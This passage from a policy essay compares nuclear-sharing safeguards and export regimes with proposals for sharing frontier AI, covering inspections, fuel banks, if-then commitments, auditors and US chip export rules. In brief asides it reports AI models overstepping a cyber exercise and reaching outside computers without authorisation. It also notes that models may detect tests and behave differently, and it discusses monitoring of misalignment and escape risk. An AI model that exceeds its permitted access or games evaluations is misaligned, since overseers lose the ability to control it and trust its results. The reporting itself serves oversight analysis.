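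Fuel stocks protect a buyer from a cut-off without requiring it to trust anyone. After the 1980 decision, an Indian official complained that the United States limited India to a one-year supply of fresh fuel, while West Germany and Japan had enough for seven or eight years, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*. But a stock softens a cut-off whether or not the buyer deserves it. In the model, with s at 0.2 and p at 0, a seven-year stock would reduce the value of continued access from 80 to about 38, because the harm from a cut-off would start seven years later. That value is still enough to secure compliance.

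When the United States and India resumed nuclear trade under an agreement that Congress approved in 2008, the United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve and to help India find other suppliers if supplies still failed. India agreed to put its civilian reactors under inspection. The United States also kept a right to demand its material back. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) lists both fuel supply and the right of return among the issues for Congress.

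Nobody can stockpile a hosted model's answers, so the nearest equivalent to a stockpile would be a notice period, during which the service continues while the customer tests a replacement. Six months' notice would have spared everyone the disruption of June 2026. But no government would promise notice for a model it thought was already helping attackers, so the agreement would need an exception for emergencies, and the supplier would decide what counted as one.

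A multilateral fuel bank comes closest to resolving the dilemma. Carter proposed one at a conference in Washington in October 1977, a month after India's shipment had been due. The IAEA opened one in Kazakhstan in 2019, with room for 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. A country can buy from it if its normal supply fails for political reasons, provided that it accepts inspection of all its nuclear material and the agency has found no diversion, conditions that would have excluded India.

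The bank in effect makes s depend on whether a country has complied. Suppose a country with access to the bank keeps 90 per cent of the benefit after an undeserved cut-off, but only 20 per cent after breaking the terms. Even with p at 0.2, complying is worth about 74 more than being cut off for a breach, compared with 29 without the bank. The country therefore still complies even if the supplier is as unreliable as before.

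An AI version could be a set of data centres, under an international body, that would run a capable model for any member in good standing that lost its usual service. This seems practical for a health ministry or a tax office, because an open-weight model would often be good enough and the agency would mainly need chips and staff. The data centres would have to be spread over several countries, or the host government could cut off the backup as well.

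Providing a backup for something like Mythos 5 would be much harder. Low-enriched uranium from one plant can replace uranium from another, but a frontier model belongs to one company, which would have to let the agency hold a copy of its weights. The US government could also refuse a licence to send them abroad. The agency would need to guard the weights against theft, replace them every few months, and decide which members were in good standing, a decision the IAEA can base on its inspections.

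## Can outsiders check that shared AI is used as promised?

An AI agency would need something like the IAEA's inspections to judge which members were in good standing. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count what they are looking for, and their system still took decades to work well.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A government starts by declaring its nuclear material and describing the plants that hold it. Operators keep accounts, and inspectors compare these with their own counts and measurements. For each accounting period they calculate:

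material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If nobody has taken any nuclear material, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be close to zero. Power stations are fairly easy to check because their fuel comes in numbered assemblies. Plants that handle liquids or powders are harder to check. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, could go missing within the margin of error.

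Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and cameras record movements around the ponds where used fuel cools. The IAEA verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. It reports that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

The agency also sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, this should be roughly the time a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts if everything else were ready. The goal is one month for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that July. It is three months for plutonium in used fuel, which a country would first have to extract.

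Inspections depend on the host government's consent. A government can reject a proposed inspector and have its own staff accompany the others (Nuclear Policy 101, 2025). After the military attacks on its nuclear sites in 2025, Iran did not give inspectors the access they wanted. In January 2026 the IAEA warned that, without declarations and access, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspection legally untenable. Other governments at least knew that the agency had missed its one-month goal by a long way.

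### From five officials to a worldwide system

The IAEA reports that in 1959, two years after it opened, its safeguards division had five professionals, two secretaries and no inspectors. Western suppliers disagreed for years about how intrusive inspections should be before accepting rules in 1961 that the Rising Powers Initiative describes as the first common standard. Those rules, set out in the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, while a large power reactor today produces about 3,000.

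The first agreements covering all of a country's nuclear material under the NPT followed in 1972. Inspectors still concentrated on what governments declared, and Iraq's secret enrichment programme showed how much they could miss. In 1997, 35 years after the first inspection, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace the change from checking individual facilities to assessing a country as a whole, an approach the agency introduced in 2004.

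The International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusions are still often limited. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 countries that had granted it wider access, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61 countries that had granted the same access, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

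### Does AI have a weapons-grade level?

In a series of blog posts on Atoms for Peace, Hatz and a co-author argue that a similar bargain over AI would be hard to strike because AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90 per cent at a power station knows that something is wrong, but no measurement of an AI model is as conclusive. Nor can anyone yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe.

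The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) makes the same point by describing bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing as steps with no peaceful purpose. That is an overstatement, since some research reactors run on bomb-grade fuel and France reprocesses used fuel for its power stations. But a country that does either has to explain why, and inspectors know which plants to watch, whereas misusing an AI model requires no comparable plant.

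A test score could serve as a threshold for one danger, such as how much a model helps beginners with laboratory work on viruses. But the score would depend on how hard the testers tried, and training after the test could raise it.

### If-then commitments

Hatz and her co-author therefore suggest that governments try to prevent dangerous capabilities and rely less on restricting hardware. Their example is the if-then commitment, which lets developers continue their work until an evaluation shows that a model has reached a capability threshold agreed in advance, and then applies restrictions. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. For instance, a developer might promise not to release a model's weights if the model can guide a beginner through making a chemical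 weapon.

A threshold is attractive for a sharing agreement because countries could agree on how to respond before they know whose model will cross it. Suppliers could share models freely below the threshold and offer only hosted access above it, provided they tested each model before releasing its weights.

Companies have tried versions of this on their own. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities. Several developers also added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Restricting a model on those grounds is cautious, but a government that wanted the model might call it an excuse.

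It can also be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, considered whether Anthropic's models of July 2026 had reached the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found this plausible, though it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

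Companies can also change their promises. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) discusses the complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists new thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible while the science is so new, but other countries will want a say in changes that affect their access.

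### What inspectors could check

The evidence an AI inspector needs depends on the promise. If a country has agreed not to train a model above a certain size, inspectors can look at chips, electricity use and training records. If it has agreed not to pass on a model's weights, they would have to look for copies, which could be on any large hard drive. They would have to see the questions people ask a model to find out whether someone is using it to design weapons. Belfield wants his proposed agency mainly to assure governments that nobody is carrying out secret frontier training runs, and that is probably easier to check than the use of a model or the copying of its weights.

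Developers can report how many chips they used in a training run and for how long, and an inspector can compare these figures with the number of chips the developer owns. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it relies mostly on the developers' own figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter rules, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²² FLOP and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

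At 30 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about 12 days to reach the lower threshold and more than three years to reach the upper one. The limit on chips would therefore catch large secret runs, but it would also apply to the health service in the earlier example, which had 80 chips. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, so a health ministry would have to admit them to a data centre that holds patients' details. No government has tried this, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. In any case, records of training would not show how people use a finished model.

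Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. These checks show who is paying for computing power, but they can miss a front company and don't show how the customer uses that power. The American rule of November 2026 makes exporters responsible for what they know about a data centre's customers, but it is too new to judge. Even a supplier that knows its customer can lose track of its chips, as Nvidia did with about 50,000 sold to Megaspeed.

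A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. This could reveal that a chip has moved from Malaysia to northern China, but not what it is computing. Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025, though no international body collects the results. Hardware that reports how a chip is used and resists tampering is further off, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all such hardware is ready to deploy.

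Capability evaluations, the most widely tried of these methods, can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. But a model may fail a test despite having the ability, either because the testers prompted it badly or because it detected the test and behaved differently. Anthropic's risk report lists the second possibility among its limitations. Evaluations also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

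Testing AI models can cause harm. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An international agency would need secure places to test models before asking countries to hand them over.

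### How sure can a resident auditor be?

A resident auditor works inside a company and can see things that outside tests don't reveal. METR has come closest to this role. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment early in 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks.

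Later that month METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) began work on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* before the new arrangement and relied only on the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal report included examples missing from the public version, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

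This falls far short of the IAEA's finding that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use, even though METR had a cooperative company and expert staff. More access helps, but it doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions.

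A foreign government would have to take those conclusions largely on trust. The IAEA also keeps commercial secrets, but an inspected country cannot delete passages from the agency's findings. Secrecy has obstructed inspection in other fields too. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a verification method for the treaty banning biological weapons partly to protect companies' confidential information.

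*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers no, because METR is too small, has social ties to AI companies' staff and works with Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. The last objection seems the most serious for an international agreement. The IAEA's board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, while METR can only publish what it finds. But even a public regulator with full legal powers would have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, a problem Cotra (2026) describes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

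Companies sometimes don't know what is happening in their own systems. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed at the time. The company also searched about 141,000 records of its models' test runs for unauthorised access to outside computers and found three cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth while collecting material requested by METR, an outside evaluator. The request was useful even though Anthropic found the case itself. The company then scanned 481 million records and found no others as serious.

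### A missing fuel rod and a misused model

In a common type of power reactor, each fuel assembly holds 264 rods and about 460 kilograms of uranium. By the time the fuel comes out, roughly 1 per cent of the uranium has turned into plutonium, or about 17 grams in each rod. An inspector might miss one rod swapped for a dummy, but one rod holds far too little plutonium for a bomb. A significant quantity takes about 460 rods, nearly two full assemblies.

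If a government replaced two of the 200 used-fuel assemblies in a storage pond with dummies, an inspector choosing assemblies at random would have to test 137 of them for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. Cameras usually make so much testing unnecessary, because used fuel is so radioactive that it has to leave in a heavy shielded container that cameras can record.

Suppose the health ministry from the earlier example hides 1,000 questions about making a nerve agent among its 100 million medical questions a year. If the ministry uses a hosted model, the provider can run a filter over the logs. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the forbidden questions and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would produce 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Two full-time reviewers, spending two minutes on each alert, could read them all in a year.

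Nuclear inspectors accept a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent in their statistical tests, according to Nuclear Policy 101. An agency that makes a few thousand checks a year can tolerate that, but at the same rate the health service would generate five million false alerts and need nearly 100 reviewers.

If the ministry runs the model on its own servers, the provider has no logs to search. The ministry could delete its records, or copy the weights to three servers in another building. Those servers would draw about 45 kilowatts and look much like other office computers.

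| | Plutonium in used fuel | Hosted model | Model on the recipient's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters in this example | About 460 rods | 1,000 questions | 1,000 questions |
| What is missing afterwards | The rods | Nothing | Nothing |
| Time needed for the forbidden step | Weeks or months to make bomb parts | Minutes | Just over three minutes on one server |
| Main evidence | Counts, seals and cameras | The provider's logs | Whatever records the recipient keeps |

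The accounting equation works because material that leaves one place is no longer there. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts would still balance. Inspectors would therefore have to rely more on people who know what is going on, and Scher and colleagues include interviews and whistleblowers in their plan. Wasil and colleagues recount that an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which was not inspected because the treaty provided for no inspectors.

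Inspectors may also have a better chance of catching what people do after they question the model. Making a nerve agent requires ingredients and a laboratory, which leave traces, but a cyberattack may require only the model and an internet connection. To check use directly, a supplier would have to keep the model on its own computers, and the ministry would have to let the supplier's reviewers read some of its patients' medical details.

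## Does it matter that companies, not governments, spread AI?

The supplier keeping those logs would almost certainly be a company. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on AI and international law, Chesterman (2025) suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. Private companies were in the nuclear export business from the start, too, but the government kept more of it in its own hands than it has with AI.

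### Government uranium, private reactors

Section 52 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* made the US government the owner of all enriched uranium and plutonium in the country. Companies that needed these materials had to lease them, as Gerety explained on behalf of the Atomic Energy Commission in *AEC Contractual Arrangements for Handling Special Nuclear Material* (1964).

Private firms built the reactors exported under Atoms for Peace, but the US Atomic Energy Commission licensed each export. American Machine and Foundry built the first reactors in Israel and Pakistan. In one batch in the late 1950s, the commission approved the company's 1,000-kilowatt reactor for Israel, a General Electric reactor of the same size for a university in Taiwan, and a much larger reactor for Sweden.

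Some companies wanted the business enough to lose money on it. ALCO Products, formerly the American Locomotive Company, reportedly underbid everyone else for a US Army reactor and lost over $2.5 million on the project, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ALCO's 1950's Nuclear Gamble*. The US government also helped American exporters. A research reactor cost a foreign buyer $500,000 to $1 million, according to Atomic Insights' *Government Support*, so the standard American grant of $350,000 covered 35 to 70 per cent of the price. India got a forty-year loan at less than 1 per cent interest for the Tarapur power station.

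Manufacturers were therefore under strong commercial pressure to sell, but they could not deliver a working reactor without a cooperation agreement, an export licence and fuel, all of which the US government controlled.

Congress ended compulsory government ownership of nuclear materials in 1964, a change that President Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the most significant amendment to the law since 1954. But the commission kept the enrichment plants, and from 1969 it could enrich uranium for American and foreign customers under long-term contracts. The NPT entered into force in 1970. So the full nuclear bargain didn't depend on the government owning the material. It was enough that the government controlled enrichment, which customers could not do without, and licensed exports.

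### Who decides in AI

No government has a comparable position in AI. Developers own the weights of the leading models, Nvidia sells most of the chips, and companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out cloud capacity. Most of the expertise is in the private sector too. Chesterman reports that about 70 per cent of people with new doctorates in AI go into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades ago.

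| Decision | Nuclear technology in the 1950s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the critical item? | The US government owned the fissile material | Developers own the weights, and mostly private firms own the chips |
| Who decides what to release? | The government decided which reactor data to declassify | The developer, unless a government intervenes |
| Who sets the price? | The government for fuel, manufacturers for reactors | Companies |
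| Who chooses the countries? | The government, through agreements and licences | Companies, within export and sanctions law |

Companies have already spread AI abroad largely without waiting for governments. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). Even if all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States were among them, at least 560 million users would be elsewhere. Unlike governments that wanted an American reactor, most of these users' governments did not have to sign an agreement first.

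### What OpenAI offers other governments

Some company programmes look a lot like the state assistance of the 1950s. In May 2025, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, under which it offers to help build data centres in partner countries, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and raise a fund for local start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). It aimed to begin with ten projects. Partner countries would also invest in Stargate, the programme through which OpenAI and its partners are building data centres in the United States.

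OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued at a conference in Malaysia that the programme would help countries determine their own future in AI, saying "Infrastructure is destiny" (Fortune, 2025). But a country has only partial control over that future if its infrastructure runs an outside company's models.

The arrangements vary a good deal. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus. In Norway, the companies Nscale and Aker were each to own half of the data centre, and OpenAI was to be an early customer. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* gives a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

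Chile's agreement of November 2026 is much looser. OpenAI and the science ministry will explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, training civil servants and mentoring start-ups. The memorandum is not binding and includes no promise to invest or buy anything, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026). The two sides will work out later what each provides. A US government export programme supports the deal.

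The El Mostrador opinion column *OpenAI en Chile* (2026) warns that Chile's hurry to modernise the state could give a corporation too much influence over priorities that the public should set. That worry seems a little early for a non-binding memorandum, and Chile already has its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries. But a ministry whose staff have all trained on one company's tools may find it hard to switch later.

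The programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. The conditions for partners are mostly principles. OpenAI says it wants to spread "democratic AI", which includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Its announcement doesn't specify a penalty for breaking that principle, or name anyone outside the company who would judge whether a partner had broken it.

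### The bargain in the Gulf

The Emirati project is AI's closest equivalent to a 1950s cooperation agreement, because it rests on a deal between two governments. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a technology partnership and plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a consortium of American companies, led by the Emirati AI firm G42, that will build the campus. G42's partners in the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. This phase is expected to cost $30 billion.

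The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for advanced chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). In the 1950s the money flowed the other way, with the United States paying part of the cost of other countries' reactors. Gulf money may soon buy influence as well, since Gulf funds are reportedly discussing a share in a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Few countries that need help with AI could offer investment on this scale.

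The US Commerce Department enforces the terms through its control of chip exports. Its rule of July 2026, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three groups in the country receive advanced chips without individual licences:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries
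- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, but only until 6 April 2027

If the two Emirati firms have not become American companies by that date, they must apply again. In *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, Mattone (2026) reports that critics fear Chinese customers could rent the computing power. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access targeted such rentals.

The amounts are large enough to matter for safety. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the agreement allows the UAE 500,000 advanced chips a year, including 100,000 for G42. G42's share would be close to the 108,000 H100s estimated earlier for a training run like Grok 4's, and newer chips are faster than the H100.

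Yet the rule does not cover testing of the models that will run on these chips. The stated grounds for the UAE's new status are its military cooperation, its investment in the United States and its own export controls. The Gulf deal is good evidence that an agreement between states can bind companies on both sides, but the United States used it to keep chips from China and attract investment, not to secure the domestic safety rules that O'Keefe and Belfield want.

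Companies also depend on governments to protect what they build abroad. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the campus over several sites, possibly putting some facilities underground, and to add air defences.

### What a government can promise

When Eisenhower approved the agreement with Turkey, he was offering uranium that his government owned. An American president who promised another country ten years of access to a frontier model would be offering a company's property, and the company might raise the price, withdraw the model or go out of business. The government would have to buy access from the company, or persuade or force the company to provide it.

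A government can buy access to AI fairly easily. In September 2026, OpenAI agreed to charge US federal, state, local and tribal governments no licence fee and half the usual price for usage, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. A supplier government could negotiate something similar for partner countries. Hosted access in the earlier health example cost $550,000 a year, so covering 100 such countries would cost $55 million a year, or half that with the same discount. It would be harder to buy a lasting promise of access, or a copy of a frontier model's weights, which the company's business depends on keeping.

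A government also has to consider what companies would sell anyway. Suppose ten million people in some country use a company's assistant and 5 per cent of them pay $20 a month, bringing in $120 million a year. If the company stayed out for three years while its home government negotiated a safety agreement, it would lose $360 million, and most of the benefit of the agreement would go to others. The company therefore has good commercial reasons to start selling at once, and after that its home government has less left to offer.

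American reactor makers, like AI companies, had an interest in selling early, but they couldn't do so without the government. A government would have to create similar control over AI companies, and it has several ways to do so.

**Licences** are the most developed of these. The Gulf rule names the firms that may receive chips, and a safety agreement could likewise admit only data centres whose operators accept inspection. Licensing can also put much of the work on exporters. When the Commerce Department eased its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, applicants had to collect a good deal of information before applying, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

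Governments can use **procurement** to influence companies that want their business. A ministry could buy only models that have passed an agreed test, or require the developer to give notice before ending a service. A large buyer has considerable influence, but a company can refuse its terms if the private market is worth more.

**Liability** rules could cover developers that need neither a licence nor a public contract. Countries in an agreement might make a company pay for harm it caused in another member country if the company had skipped the required tests. Victims would still have to trace the harm to a particular model, and no company could pay for the worst catastrophes.

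The rules also have to leave companies willing to take part. The United States and India reopened nuclear trade in 2008, but an Indian law of 2010 exposed reactor suppliers to claims after an accident. Neither government could make American manufacturers accept that risk, and fifteen years later American companies had still not built a new power reactor in India.

International organisations have even less power over companies than over governments. Chesterman notes that the UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, only "encourages" the private sector to obey existing law. The nuclear system avoids this problem because the NPT binds states, which are then responsible for regulating their own companies. An AI treaty could work the same way.

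### One person's decision

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each individually decide whether to release models that other people might eventually use to cause harm on the scale of a nuclear attack, although releasing a model could not itself kill millions of people in half an hour. She finds the nuclear analogy helpful insofar as it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

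The contrast with AI is clearer for nuclear exports than for nuclear launches. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, every cooperation agreement had to go to the President and a congressional committee. Nobody at American Machine and Foundry could have sent a reactor to Israel on his own authority. The chief executive of an AI company can make a model available in most of the world without any comparable procedure.

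Boards, investors and staff can object to executives' decisions. Companies can also withdraw a hosted model more easily than Gibbons's comparison suggests. The comparison fits the release of open weights better.

### Can a government overrule the company?

A strong objection to this is that companies spread AI only as long as governments let them. The US order of June 2026 cut off every user's access to two of Anthropic's models within hours. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department broad power over exports and exempts it from the usual requirement to consult the public, so the July rule on the UAE took effect without a comment period. The President can go further under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out.

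Most of these powers are better for stopping a company than for making it help. An export order can keep a model out of a country, but it can't make a developer collect speech data in Chichewa, keep prices low for ten years or send engineers to a health ministry. The Defense Production Act could in principle require a company to provide some services, though the US government would struggle to justify helping a clinic in Malawi as national defence. A sharing agreement needs both kinds of power, because the recipient has to believe that the government can deliver the benefits as well as withhold them.

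Private ownership may even help. O'Keefe thinks Chips for Peace would probably work best if private companies did most frontier development and their governments regulated them rigorously and in good faith. A government may find it harder to restrain its own AI project, especially a military one. The NPT has the same weakness, since it doesn't require the nuclear-weapon states to open their weapons programmes to inspection.

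The history of American regulation supports him. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The new regulator, which had no exports to promote, voted unanimously against sending fuel to Tarapur in 1980.

But O'Keefe's condition of rigorous regulation is hard to meet, and he warns that governments may go easy on companies they see as national champions. Chesterman finds that most states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage, and that corporate lawyers have badly outmatched government lawyers trying to apply existing laws. In the UAE, the regulator and the company are hard to separate. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, so an Emirati official who found the firm breaking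 a safety agreement would have to report it to people very close to him.

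## Do competing suppliers weaken the conditions?

Even a government with complete control over its own companies would face competition from suppliers in other countries. A recipient that dislikes one supplier's conditions can take a slightly worse product from another that asks for less, so every supplier has a reason to relax its conditions. Nuclear exporters faced this problem from the 1950s and did not agree on strict common terms until 1992. In AI the main rivals are the United States and China, and each government now has a programme for supplying other countries.

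What a supplier can ask for depends on how much better its offer is than the next one. If a recipient is choosing between suppliers A and B:

most that A's conditions can cost the recipient = value of A's technology − (value of B's technology − cost of B's conditions)

Suppose supplier A's technology is worth 10 to the recipient and supplier B's is worth 8 (the numbers are invented). If B isn't selling, A can impose conditions with a burden of up to 10. If B sells on conditions with a burden of 5, A can impose a burden of up to 7. But B can then win the deal by asking for less, and A can respond in the same way. Eventually B imposes no conditions, and A can impose a burden of no more than 2, the difference in value between the two technologies. The two suppliers could stop this by both insisting on a burden of 6. But the recipient would then choose A, so B would have a reason to ask for less.

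### How nuclear exporters undercut each other

Israel acquired two research reactors in the early years of nuclear trade. The United States supplied one at Soreq under Atoms for Peace, with inspections. France supplied a much larger one at Dimona under a secret 1957 agreement, without international inspections, and Israel is widely believed to have made the plutonium for its weapons there. Stricter American terms at Soreq would not have affected Dimona.

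After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, seven exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on common rules, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They included the Soviet Union and France. France had not joined the NPT, so it was not bound by the treaty's rule on exports. In guidelines published in 1978, members agreed to require inspection of whatever they exported, protection against theft, and their consent before the buyer passed on certain items. They also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

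The members kept competing. In June 1975, during the London talks, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the United States had refused to provide. In 1979 Canada and West Germany competed to supply Argentina with a new power station. Canada, after its experience with India, required inspection of all Argentina's nuclear facilities, while West Germany required inspection only of what it supplied. West Germany won the order even though the Canadian bid was several hundred million dollars cheaper. Argentina had other reasons to prefer the German design, but it was evidently willing to pay a good deal to keep inspectors out of its other plants.

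In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group began requiring inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, but members still made exceptions for friendly countries. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, despite objections that the group's rules forbade it.

### The American offer

The Biden administration made the most systematic attempt so far to put conditions on AI exports. Its AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, such as Japan and Britain, could buy advanced chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. Each of the roughly 150 remaining countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and the UAE, could import about 50,000 H100s in total through 2027.

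A country in this middle tier could double its limit by signing an agreement with the United States on matters such as export controls and technology security. A company based there could get more, up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, if it met American security standards for its buildings, networks and staff. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit, so the health service's 80 chips in the earlier example would have been exempt.

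The conditions were meant to keep chips away from China and prevent the theft of model weights. A country could satisfy them without testing any models or regulating any developers. But unlike O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans, the rule specified how many chips a country would get.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department objected to the burden on companies and to the diplomatic damage from treating dozens of countries as second-tier. Microsoft and Nvidia had also warned that the limits would drive customers to China, which was more plausible for models than for chips, since China had few advanced chips to spare. In the same week, Trump announced the partnership with the UAE, which has since been allowed 500,000 chips a year. The old rule would have let the country import 50,000 in total over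 about three years, unless the companies involved had earned special status.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead promoted exports. Under the plan, officials were to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies, according to MeriTalk. An executive order followed the same day, and the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program that October, as Abrams describes in *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

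A full-stack package contains everything a customer needs to run AI. The Department of Commerce's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists five layers:

1. chips, servers, cloud services and other infrastructure
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for uses such as health care, farming or government

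An American company must lead each group of suppliers, and at least 51 per cent of the hardware by value should normally be American. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", such as China. The department also excludes packages containing open-weight models from those countries, so a ministry that wants to run China's Kimi on American chips has to arrange it outside the programme. In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the models or most of the hardware, but only in its own country, which partly meets the demand for sovereign AI.

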